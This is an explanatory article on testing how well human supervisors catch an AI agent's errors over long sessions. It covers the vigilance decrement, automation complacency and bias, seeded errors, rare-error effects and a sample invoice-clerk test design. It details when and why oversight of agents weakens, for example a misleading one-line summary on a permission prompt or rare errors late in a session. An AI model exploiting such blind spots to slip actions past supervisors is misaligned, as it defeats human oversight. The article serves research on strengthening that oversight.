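# Usability testing of human oversight: measuring when supervisors stop catching errors in long sessions

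## What is tested when a person supervises a machine

Usability testing of human oversight uses experiments to measure how well people notice the errors of an autonomous system they supervise, and whether they notice fewer as a session goes on. The supervisor is the person who watches or approves the system's actions and can stop or correct them. A session is one unbroken stretch of supervision.

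Suppose an engineer spends two hours supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by issuing its own commands, while it moves a company's customer records to a new database. Before each command runs, the engineer must approve or deny it by clicking on a permission prompt. A prompt appears about every thirty seconds, and nearly all the commands are harmless. At minute 107, after seeing deletions only of temporary files, the engineer approves the 214th command, which deletes a folder that holds the only backup.

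That approval alone reveals little about why the engineer missed the error. The engineer may have stopped reading an hour earlier. They may have read the command but not known which folder held the backup, in which case they would have missed the error at minute five as well. Or the window may have cut off the end of a long folder name. Shorter shifts would help with only the first of these problems, so a test of oversight is useful to the extent that it can distinguish between them.

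### Approving, watching and reviewing

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work that a machine does and a person oversees. The chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, written for a study of tank crews, traces the idea to Sheridan, who in 1970 described a shift from active to supervisory control. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) says that direct control involves planning, deciding and acting, while monitoring involves only scanning information and comparing it with what the person has learned to expect.

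The engineer in the example approves each action. The command waits, nothing happens until the person answers, and every item leaves a recorded decision.

When a person supervises a live process, the machine carries on unless they step in, and a missed error leaves no trace except the absence of a response. Part-automated driving works this way. In the standard scheme, as described in *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver monitors the road. At level 3 the system monitors the road too, and the driver is only the fallback. The paper cites an analysis in which one such vehicle needed its driver once every 150 to 250 miles on public roads. A tester has to decide what the driver is responsible for before staging a failure, because a silent failure tests whether the driver notices, while a failure that the car announces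 tests how quickly the driver can take over.

Supervisors can also review work after it is finished. An engineer who reads an agent's whole batch of code changes before release can set the pace and go back over earlier changes, and the errors remain in the code to be found. But the review comes too late to prevent anything the agent did to live systems while it was working.

These differences probably affect how fast performance falls. The British psychologist Broadbent (1958) surveyed the early experiments on prolonged watching in *Perception and Communication*. In one, Fraser asked people to spot an occasional odd-sized circle in a long series. Detection declined over the session when each circle was visible for one second, but not when it was visible for more than two. In Broadbent's own test with twenty dials, a dangerous reading stayed in view until someone acted, and people responded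 as fast at the end as at the beginning. That looks encouraging for reviewers and, up to a point, for people who answer permission prompts, since a prompt also stays until someone answers it. But the supervisor decides how long the prompt stays, and clicking "approve" after half a second makes it a brief signal.

### A usability test as an experiment on behaviour

In a usability test, people who resemble the intended users carry out realistic tasks in realistic conditions while the tester records what they do. Participants' opinions are a useful supplement, but someone who reports having felt alert may still have approved the deletion of a backup. Similarly, McWilliams and Ward point out that questionnaires completed after a drive depend on the driver's memory and cannot trace changes in attention during the drive.

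Most usability tests look for design faults. A handful of people try the product, often talking aloud while a moderator sits beside them, and the designers change the product between participants. One participant may be enough to reveal a fault. If one engineer cannot see the end of the folder name, the window is too narrow, and the designers don't need to know what percentage of engineers would have the same trouble.

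A test that estimates a rate has to meet stricter conditions. The design must stay fixed, participants must receive no help, and there must be enough participants and errors to give a reasonably precise estimate. If six engineers out of ten catch the deletion, the observed rate is 60 percent, but the conventional 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent. This result shows that not everyone catches the error, but it rules out little else.

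Methods used to find faults in a screen can also distort the estimate of how performance declines over a long session. Fraser once failed to find the usual decline in a watching task and suspected that his presence in the room was the cause. He tested this, and Broadbent reports that the experimenter's presence improved performance sharply. Moderators ordinarily sit beside the participant when the aim is to improve a screen, but in a test of long sessions their presence may remove the decline that the test is meant to measure.

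### Errors, catches and the ways of missing them

A seeded error is one that the experimenter plants in the system's actions or output. In the example, a tester could plant one by changing the folder name in prompt 214. If the agent had started rounding every invoice down at prompt 90 on its own, that would be a natural error, and the tester might never learn of it. The tester can say with confidence what share of errors the supervisor missed only for seeded errors, because those are the only ones whose total number is known.

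The catch rate is the share of errors presented that the supervisor detects. A supervisor who detects eight out of ten has a catch rate of 80 percent. This figure means little without the false alarms, which are correct items that the supervisor wrongly rejects, such as a harmless deletion of temporary files. An engineer who denies all 240 prompts catches every error but also blocks the work needed to create the new database. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, false alarms also tend to decline during a watch, so part of a falling catch rate may reflect a growing reluctance to object rather than a weaker ability to tell good items from bad.

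The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare events as time on a monitoring task increases. A group of supervisors whose detection rate falls from 90 percent of errors in the first half-hour to 60 percent in the last shows a decrement, while a group that catches only 60 percent throughout performs poorly without one. Broadbent describes a real case of steady but poor performance, in which Elliott's listeners showed no decline over a session but needed far louder sounds throughout than people who were expecting a signal.

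Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability and the stakes warrant. It can occur without fatigue, as when an engineer who has seen the agent behave well all week answers email from the first minute of Monday's session. Gouraud and colleagues define complacency a little differently, as an uncritical reliance that leads people to think the system more competent than it is. This definition emphasizes a belief, which testers cannot observe directly, though they can record what supervisors look at and which errors supervisors catch.

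A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and others, which Gouraud and colleagues cite as the first empirical evidence of complacency, also helps distinguish complacency from the vigilance decrement. Participants without pilot training did tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring in a flight simulation. They detected over 70 percent of engine faults when they monitored the engine by hand. They detected substantially fewer when automation monitored the engine and they had to watch for its failures while still doing the other two tasks by hand. Detection did not fall in this way when supervising the automation was their only task. Complacency of this kind arises when a person divides attention between a trusted machine and other work, whereas a vigilance decrement can appear even when monitoring is the person's only task.

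Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Suppose the agent adds a line to prompt 214 describing the command as a removal of temporary files. An alert engineer reads that line, believes it, and does not read the folder name underneath. The engineer was paying attention to the prompt, so a rest break would not have helped. A tester could check for the bias by removing the line from half of the prompts.

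In practice the three overlap, and accident reports seldom separate them. According to Gouraud and colleagues, Mosier and others analysed incidents in a NASA aviation database and found that 77 percent of those involving suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. Unlike an accident investigator, an experimenter can vary time on task, competing work and machine advice one at a time.

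### Mackworth's clock

Laboratory study of these failures began with a problem among British radar observers in the Second World War, who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looking for the blips of German submarines. They missed more blips as the watch went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to try. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

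Mackworth reduced the radar operator's job to watching a pointer on a blank dial. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, the six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface by the same distance every second but occasionally skipped a step, which the participant had to report. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one movement in a hundred. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

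People detected considerably more signals in the first half-hour of the two-hour watch than in any later half-hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the drop in detection at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a more gradual decline for the rest of the session. Other laboratories found similar declines, and *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces three of their curves, all with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection falls from near 85 percent of signals to about 75, and in the other two it falls from around 70 to slightly above 50. Shalev's word for the decline, "drastic", describes its speed better than its size, since people still caught at least half of the signals late in the watch.

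The decline also occurred outside the laboratory. Broadbent reports that the Royal Air Force found a similar rapid drop when it checked its records of submarine detections against the time since the start of each operator's watch.

Mackworth also tested ways to prevent the decline. Performance stayed roughly constant when two people alternated every half-hour. A telephone call after an hour, asking the participant to do even better, restored full efficiency for about half an hour. A loudspeaker message after each signal, confirming a catch or pointing out a miss, kept performance up for the whole two hours. A tester who tells participants what they have missed should therefore expect little decline. Telling people to be especially watchful while a marker crossed a danger zone had no effect.

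The variant most relevant to the engineer with the permission prompts is by Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews, which Broadbent also describes. Participants pressed one key for the double jump and another for every ordinary jump, so they were responding all the time instead of only watching. Their performance still declined, so having to answer every item evidently doesn't guarantee that a person keeps examining each one.

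It is unclear how general the decline is. Broadbent's evidence does not support a conclusion as strong as Shalev's, that maintaining performance over long periods is beyond human capacity. In Mackworth's own radar task, performance declined little when the echo was bright, and several other watching tasks produced no decline. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies and found that for stationary signals the loss was small and almost all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as the clock's, produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to additional eye fatigue. He also thought the decline "more presumed than established", largely because few experimenters had measured how well their participants could detect the signal before the watch began.

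Teichner also criticized experimenters who averaged their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, because this hid the part of the curve where change was fastest. The clock experiments cannot establish whether approvals follow the same course, but if they do, most of the loss sets in well before minute 107. A tester who plants the first error after half an hour could then see no decline and wrongly conclude that supervisors do not tire.

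### Bainbridge's ironies

Noyes counts the clock test as a major milestone in the study of human supervisory control, although its participants were not supervising anything. No machine made decisions for them, and they had not come to trust one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the connection to automation in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay mainly about industrial process plants.

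Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but cannot automate all of it. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) quotes Bainbridge's two categories for the work that remains: "to monitor" and "to take over". Monitoring means waiting for rare failures, and Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep this up for much more than half an hour when very little happens. If the machine has the job because it decides better or faster than the operator, the operator is also poorly placed to judge whether its decisions are right. Taking over is hard because the skill it demands fades while the machine does the work, and the operator has to step in when something has already gone wrong.

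The essay explains why a supervisor's presence is weak evidence of effective supervision. It reports no experiment and no figures for how often supervisors catch errors, and it leaves open how weak the evidence is and how that varies with the person and the length of the session.

### The parts of the measurement

To answer those questions for the engineer and the agent, a tester first needs a session with suitable participants, a believable task, a realistic length and the other work that would normally compete for attention. The tester then adds the seeded errors, which should be rare enough to resemble real ones and equally hard to spot early or late in the session. In one simple design, half of the participants see the backup deletion at minute 7 and the other half at minute 107. If both groups miss it equally often, time on task is probably not the cause, and the tester should look at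 the prompt or at what the engineers knew.

Before the test, the tester has to decide whether denying a faulty command is enough to count as a catch, or whether the engineer must also identify what was wrong. The tester also has to count how often engineers deny harmless commands. The change in the catch rate over time is an estimate with its own uncertainty, and it has to be based on many people because one person produces too few catches and misses to show a trend.

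Interpreting the results is the hardest part. If only one prompt in 240 is harmful, an engineer who approves everything unread gets 239 right, and so does a careful engineer who misses the harmful one. Telling them apart requires evidence of what each examined before approving.

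## Designing a session that resembles real supervision

Whether an engineer reads a prompt before approving it depends on how busy they are, how well the agent has done so far and what happens if they hold up the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little depended on the result and after a run of good output. A first session with an agent in a quiet laboratory has no time pressure and no run of good output behind it, so it probably makes people look more careful than they are at work.

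### Validation testing of medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices have a developed method for making tests realistic, called human factors validation. The main American description is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's August 2026 revision mostly updates terminology and leaves the core expectations for testing unchanged.

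The manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, those that would or could cause serious harm if the user did them wrongly or not at all. Severity matters more than likelihood because nobody can predict how often people will make a particular error. Reports of past incidents also help. The testers in *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring* wrote their scenarios after reading three years of problem reports on similar devices.

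The manufacturer then recruits at least 15 people from each group of users, normally excluding its own employees, and gives them the training that real users would get. Testing starts an hour or some days later, because people forget what they learn. The test has to reproduce any conditions that could affect performance, such as dim light, several alarms at once or other work. *Human Factors Usability and Validation Studies of a Glucagon Autoinjector* describes an emergency injection test in which staff laid a mannequin on the floor and played a recording of sirens, car horns and voices.

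Participants work without help and without thinking aloud. Afterwards, an interviewer asks them what happened in each error and why. The manufacturer compares their answers with what observers saw, looks for the root cause, and changes the design, instructions or training if that would reduce the risk.

Under this method, noticing an irreversible deletion would be a critical task for the engineer supervising the database migration, and noticing a badly named temporary file would be unimportant. The tester would also have to find out why each engineer who missed the deletion did so.

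The minimum of 15 participants is less useful here. *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* explains the reasoning behind it. If a fault affects a quarter of users, the chance of seeing it at least once with *n* participants is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is about 76 percent for five and 99 percent for fifteen. Fifteen participants are enough to discover that a button is hard to find, but not to measure a decline in how many errors supervisors catch.

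### Participants and their other work

Participants need enough expertise to recognize an error. If students who know no accounting miss a wrong payment, the tester learns little about accountants. Long experience is not enough, though. *AI and the ironies of automation* quotes Bainbridge's warning that a skilled operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Participants should have the same mix of manual and supervisory experience as the real supervisors, and the tester should record how recently each of them did the job by hand.

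Participants should also know the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operates a web browser. Participants in the first study were employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents but had never used this one. That is reasonable for testing whether a display is clear. In a long session, however, newcomers might spend the first hour learning the screen, and their improvement could hide a decline in attention. They would also have had no time to start trusting the agent.

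A realistic session also gives supervisors other work to do. In the 1993 flight simulation, complacency appeared when people had other tasks, so a tester who removes those tasks may also remove the complacency. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants run three browser tasks at once, and eight of the 12 said they would want to leave the agent running and do something else. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, so collecting participants' phones would remove a distraction that supervisors have at work.

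### An agent that makes the same errors for everyone

A live agent may make different errors with each participant. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one of nine attempts to order a pizza produced the wrong result, as did ten of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. Some participants also changed the task partway through, so the researchers had to check each result by hand and adjust what counted as correct. In the next study, they showed participants completed runs and asked whether the agent's answer was right.

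Replaying finished runs gives every participant the same errors at the same points. It also lets the tester check every item beforehand, so few natural errors go unnoticed. Dissanayake and colleagues controlled errors in a programming experiment with 36 people. Their agent returned correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Silent defects test vigilance better, because a visible failure alerts the supervisor.

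The drawback is that a recording cannot respond. If the engineer denies a command and asks the agent for its reasons, the script needs a prepared answer, and an odd one may reveal that the agent is not really working. A hidden person can play the agent instead, which researchers call a Wizard of Oz study. This operator can answer any question, but responds slowly and gets tired. If the answers become slower or clumsier in the third hour, the tester cannot separate the effects of the operator's fatigue from the supervisor's own decline. A script with prepared replies to the most likely objections is usually better for long sessions.

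### The evidence on the screen

The supervisor must be able to find evidence of every seeded error, and finding it should take as much effort as it does at work. In the pizza task, the agent reported in its log that it had added three items to the basket when it had added only two, and one participant believed the report. Nobody could have caught this error if the screen showed only the log, but almost anyone could have if it also showed the basket in large type beside the log.

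Additions to an interface that look helpful can make people less careful. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 people solved traffic-route problems with advice from an AI, and a system that explained its advice encouraged more complacent behaviour. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in their third study, tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A tester should therefore use the same interface that supervisors use at work, and test any proposed improvement separately.

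### The length of the session

Medical-device tests are often too short to show a late decline. In *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026), 22 intensive-care nurses had 20 minutes to do 18 tasks. *A Companion App to Support Rheumatology Patients Treated with Certolizumab Pegol* describes sessions of 105 minutes, but the moderator allowed only about three to ten minutes for each task. A new task every few minutes probably restores attention, much as the telephone call did in Mackworth's experiment.

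Errors in short sessions can also decrease with practice, the opposite of a vigilance decrement. In *A Novel Digital Pill System for Medication Adherence Measurement and Reporting*, 17 participants made use errors only on their first attempt at a task. Oh and colleagues attributed some of their nurses' errors to unfamiliarity with the system, and expected certain errors to become rarer with training and use. A monitoring system could pass a short test even if nurses would overlook its warnings in the third hour of a shift.

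Usability testing does not require short sessions. The FDA recommends repeating critical tasks in the test when people repeat them in ordinary use, and supervising an agent consists almost entirely of such repetition. A session should last as long as supervisors normally work between breaks. Participants should practise beforehand until they stop improving. Otherwise, improvement from practice may offset the decline from fatigue, and their error detection may appear steady throughout the session.

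### What supervisors gain or lose by objecting

Approving usually has no immediate downside for a supervisor, while objecting delays the work and may require an explanation. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that supervisors need time, training and authority to intervene effectively. If engineers at work must justify each denial to an impatient colleague, a test in which they can deny a command with one click will overstate how often they object. Paying them a bonus for each error they catch would also inflate their objections, and would reveal that there are errors to find.

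Supervisors may also check more carefully if they are held accountable for it. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) examined this in six role-play experiments with 1,370 people, including 160 retail workers. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency and accepted or rejected four AI-generated posts for a clothing shop. Two were accurate, one wrongly said the shop was open around the clock, and one wrongly promised free shipping on all orders. One group had to verify everything thoroughly, justify its decisions and submit the posts to a manager. The other was told that a basic check was enough and that the posts could go straight to the client. Neither group knew beforehand that some posts were wrong.

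In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency. In the three that tested whether complacency was linked to people's decisions, those with higher scores were more likely to accept false output. Their scores made no significant difference to their decisions about the accurate posts, so they were not simply approving more of everything.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Once Le and Kunz took complacency into account, accountability had no significant direct link with accepting or rejecting. Their analysis also used how accountable people said they felt, not which instructions they had received. In the first experiment, the instructions raised the average rating of this feeling only slightly, from 5.63 to 6.07. It is still unknown how many more errors people would catch if they expected a manager to review their work.

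Two of the later experiments suggest when accountability matters most. In one, about a customer's refund, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the refund procedure was complicated and participants also read that they had several urgent jobs waiting. With only one of these pressures, or neither, the link was not statistically significant. But participants did not have to do the urgent jobs. In the other experiment, about a warranty claim, complacent people were more inclined than others to trust faulty output if the company judged them on following procedure, but not if it judged them on the result. That is plausible, since someone judged on opening every document can open them all without reading them.

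Each participant in these experiments reviewed between one and four outputs, so the results don't show whether accountability still helps after two hours. Until someone tests that, the safest course is to hold participants accountable in the same way as supervisors in the real job.

### What participants may know

People who know the tester has planted errors will search for them, and will probably catch more than they would at work, as Elliott's comparison of listeners suggests.

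Lying to participants creates other problems. If the tester says the agent is practically faultless, people may relax because of that statement, and the test then measures their response to a lie. They also haven't agreed to what actually happens, and may later feel that the tester tricked them into failing at their job.

As a middle course, testers can tell participants that they are taking part in an evaluation without saying which behaviour it concerns. The consent form can state what the testers will record, and say that they have prepared some of the material and will explain the details afterwards. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, did something similar with 12 nurses in a simulated intensive care unit. The nurses gave written consent and knew that they were evaluating a pump, but not that an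 assistant would set off two alarms by putting an air bubble in the infusion line and unplugging the pump.

In a long session, people who know that someone is evaluating them may be unusually careful at first and then gradually forget about the evaluation, which would look like a vigilance decrement. A practice session on an earlier day, with the same recording equipment, should reduce this effect.

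The tester begins the debriefing by asking participants what they thought the test was for, because anyone who guessed correctly may have behaved differently. The tester then explains that some errors were planted and caused no real harm, and offers to delete the participant's data. Employers should not receive individual results, because an employee could lose a promotion for missing a planted error. Participants also need to keep the planted errors secret until testing ends, because one who tells coworkers could spoil the data from a whole department.

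### A three-hour test of invoice clerks

Suppose several companies use the same agent to process suppliers' invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, then proposes a payment, which a clerk approves or returns. The developer wants to know whether clerks catch fewer wrong payments late in the morning than early on. The developer could specify the test as follows.

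| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Participants | 60 accounts clerks who have used the agent daily for at least a month and had no part in developing it |
| Practice | One hour on an earlier day, with the same screen and recording equipment |
| Session | 9 a.m. to noon, with no scheduled break and no observer in the room |
| Items | 240 proposed payments, one every 45 seconds, each of which waits in a queue until the clerk answers |
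| Seeded errors | 12 wrong payments, four in each hour, the first within ten minutes |
| Other work | 36 emails from suppliers, one every five minutes, each of which needs a short reply |
| Evidence | The agent's one-line reason on the main screen, with the invoice, purchase order and delivery record one click away |
| Objecting | The clerk chooses a reason and writes a sentence, and does not learn whether the objection was right |
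| Accountability | A finance manager from outside the company discusses ten of the clerk's decisions afterwards, as auditors do in the real job |
| Pay | The clerk's normal hourly wage, with no bonus for catching errors |
| Records | Every decision and its time, every document the clerk opens, and a video of the screen |

At minute 135, for example, the agent proposes to pay $4,000 for 40 chairs at $100 each. Its stated reason, that the amount matches the purchase order, is true. But the delivery record shows that only 30 chairs arrived, so the company owes $3,000. To catch the error, the clerk has to open the delivery record rather than rely on the agent's reason.

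The agent processes all 240 invoices before the test. Two accountants correct any natural errors they find, and the tester then adds the 12 seeded errors. During the session, each clerk sees these stored proposals, so they all supervise the same work. When a clerk returns a payment, it leaves the queue. This is less realistic than a live agent, which might correct the payment and submit it again, but it prevents one objection from changing the rest of the session.

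Payments arrive at a fixed rate, so clerks cannot go home early by rushing. But rushing does leave them more time for the emails, so they have the same reason to skim as they do at work. Clerks may leave the desk or stop altogether, and the tester records when they do.

After the session, the tester asks what the clerk thought the test was about, explains the planted errors and shows the clerk each wrong payment they approved. The clerk then tries to find the mistake in each one. A clerk who still cannot see what is wrong with the chair payment probably lacked the knowledge to catch it at any point in the session, or could not make sense of the screen. If the clerk finds the mistake at once, the tester can check the log of opened documents to see whether the clerk looked at the delivery record the first time.

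The same test could answer the question that Le and Kunz left open. The developer could tell only half of the clerks to expect a discussion of their decisions, then see whether those clerks catch more errors and whether any advantage lasts until noon. With 30 clerks in each half, however, the test could reliably detect only a large difference.

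## Making and placing seeded errors

If no clerk could have spotted some of the 12 wrong payments in the invoice test, or if the harder ones came late in the morning, the catch rate will depend more on how the errors were chosen and placed than on the clerks' attention.

Radiology offers a good model for making and placing seeded errors. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied how many breast cancers radiologists miss during ordinary screening. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms into a hospital screening service's daily work. Fifty contained cancers, and 50 came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. Each mammogram carried an invented name and patient number but the patient's true year of birth. None of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that a case did not belong.

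### Choosing and checking the errors

The tester first lists the errors that would do the most harm, much as a medical device manufacturer lists critical tasks. For the invoice agent, these might include paying for goods that never arrived, paying the same invoice twice, and sending money to a bank account that a fraudster has substituted for the supplier's. A company's records of past mistakes are the best source of examples, as long as they include mistakes that clerks overlooked at the time, because these are the hardest to catch. For example, some of the mammograms that Evans and colleagues planted were ones a radiologist had originally read as normal, a year or two before another screening revealed cancer.

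The tester then writes the individual errors. Each should be one that the agent could plausibly make, on a screen that otherwise looks the same as usual. The payment for 40 chairs is plausible because an agent might check the purchase order but not the delivery record. A misspelt supplier's name would reveal that the error was planted if the agent never misspells anything.

It helps to write a correct version of each payment that contains an error, such as one for an order of 40 chairs of which all 40 arrived. With 24 such pairs, each clerk can see 12 payments with the error and the other 12 without it. The tester then learns how often clerks return the chair payment when nothing is wrong with it. The 50 normal mammograms served the same purpose.

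Next, an expert who did not write the errors looks for them on the screen the clerks will use. The tester gives the expert plenty of time and a warning that something may be wrong. The expert has to name the fault and point to the document that proves it. The tester rewrites or drops any error the expert cannot find.

Attentive people may still miss an error that passes this check. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms, knowing that they were in a study, they still missed 12 percent of the cancers. A tester who expects attentive people to catch everything would wrongly blame such misses on inattention.

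### Silent and visible errors

Some errors produce a visible signal, as when the agent stops with an error message or a red warning appears because no purchase order matches the invoice. A silent error, such as the chair payment, looks like normal work until the supervisor makes a specific check. To catch a substituted bank account, for instance, the clerk has to compare the account number with the one in the supplier's file.

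For each silent error, the tester should write down beforehand which check would reveal it and which document the clerk must open to make that check.

A single catch rate for visible and silent errors would be misleading. Suppose six of the 12 errors are visible and six are silent. A clerk who catches every visible error and no silent ones scores 50 percent, as does a clerk who catches half of each, but only the second is checking the proposals. Because visible failures also alert supervisors, the simplest design for a test of long sessions is to plant only silent errors and correct any visible ones in the stored proposals.

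### Difficulty and position

A pilot shows how hard each error is to catch. Clerks who will not take part in the main test review the errors at the start of a short session, with no emails to answer, and the tester records how many of them miss each one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, also used miss rates to measure the difficulty of artificial weapons in airport X-rays. They had a year of airport records, in which each weapon appeared about 375 times on average. A pilot with 20 clerks is much less precise. If 16 of them catch an error, the 95 percent confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 56 to 94 percent.

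The pilot can identify errors that everyone catches or that hardly anyone does, neither of which will probably show a decline. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, cite an experiment in which a fifth of the items were targets. Within ten minutes, detection fell from 97 to 93 percent for high-contrast targets and from 95 to 83 percent for low-contrast ones. A tester who used only high-contrast targets would have concluded that performance barely changed. However, if testers remove the easiest and hardest errors, the average catch rate describes only the selected errors, not the whole range that the agent makes.

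The errors also have to be equally difficult early and late in the session. Suppose the tester divides the 12 errors into three sets of four, and fresh clerks would catch 95 percent of the errors in set A, 80 percent in set B and 65 percent in set C. If everyone sees A in the first hour, B in the second and C in the third, the catch rate will fall by 30 percentage points even if nobody's attention changes. The opposite order could hide a real decline of 30 points.

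Rotating the sets solves this. Twenty clerks, chosen at random, see them in the order A, B, C, another 20 in the order B, C, A, and the last 20 in the order C, A, B. Each set then appears equally often in each hour, so clerks who stayed fresh would average 80 percent in every hour. This works even if the pilot was too small to show that C was harder than A. Within each hour, a computer places the errors at random, except for the one that has to come in the first ten minutes, so clerks can't learn to expect a wrong payment every quarter of an hour.

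### Blocking the effects and logging the exposure

Planting errors in live work requires more care than in the invoice test, where approving a stored proposal moves no money. With live payments, the software has to stop a seeded one after the clerk approves it, and the approval has to look the same and take as long as any other. Evans and colleagues kept their seeded cases out of the hospital's official reports. They revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it.

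An agent adds another problem because its next steps may depend on the last one. If the engineer approves a seeded deletion of the backup, the software must keep the folder, but the agent has to continue as if the folder were gone, or the engineer will notice something odd. This is another reason to use a recording or a copy of the system where possible.

Finally, for each exposure, the tester logs which error appeared, when, for how long, and what the supervisor could see without scrolling or opening anything. A seeded payment still waiting in the queue at noon does not count as a miss, because the clerk has not responded to it.

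### Rare errors are easier to miss

Seeding too many errors, even if each one is well made, can make a test overstate the share of errors supervisors would catch in real use, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect occurs even when an item stays on the screen until the person answers, as a proposed payment or a permission prompt does.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated the effect with ordinary volunteers in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. They asked the volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a rough imitation of an X-rayed suitcase. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. They were also much quicker to decide that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

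Planting common errors alongside the rare ones does not stop people from missing the rare ones. In a version of the experiment that mixed common and rare tools, people missed 11 percent of the common ones, 25 percent of the rarer ones and 52 percent of the rarest.

Professionals show a similar pattern. The radiologists in the hospital study missed 30 percent of the planted cancers during their daily work, where about one case in a hundred showed cancer, including the planted ones. They missed only 12 percent of the same cancers in the later experiment, where half of the cases showed cancer. All six readers in the experiment found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed at work.

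Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the readers in the experiment also knew they were in one. Evans and colleagues argue that, if anything, readers should have been more motivated when the patients appeared to be real. Even so, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about seeding errors frequently and about using participants who expect them.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found the effect in airport staff, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The largest differences come from a luggage-screening game. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from the game and found that detection increased with the logarithm of how often an item appeared. Players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than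 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

The effect is strong across the literature, though it does not appear in every experiment. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required considerably more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) describes an experiment in which rarity did not increase misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

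Researchers disagree somewhat about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame wandering attention more than reluctance to report a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) mentions a simpler explanation for some tasks: people get so used to pressing the "nothing here" button that they press it too soon. This possibility should concern anyone who studies permission prompts, where the usual answer is "approve".

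The most important result for a test of long sessions is that the frequency of errors can determine whether detection declines at all. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues had people watch dots drift towards an object and press a button whenever a dot failed to turn away. When half of the relevant dots were faulty, the miss rate fell at first and then settled at about 17 percent. When only 6 percent were faulty, it rose over roughly half an hour to as much as 76 percent in the final block. The 76 percent figure is imprecise because each person saw only two faulty dots per block, but the miss rates in the two conditions moved in opposite directions. If half of the payments in the invoice test were wrong, clerks might stay alert until noon, which would falsely reassure the developer.

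### How many errors to plant

The tester therefore has to trade a realistic error rate against a precise measurement. Suppose the agent proposes one wrong payment in every 240 in real work. A test with one seeded error per clerk would match this rate, but 60 clerks would encounter only 60 errors, or 20 in each hour. If they caught 16 of the 20 in the last hour, the confidence interval would again run from 56 to 94 percent, so the test could detect only a very large decline. Seeding 12 errors per clerk gives 240 in each hour and narrows the interval around 80 percent to about five points either way, or somewhat more because each clerk contributes several answers. But it also makes wrong payments 12 times as common as in real work.

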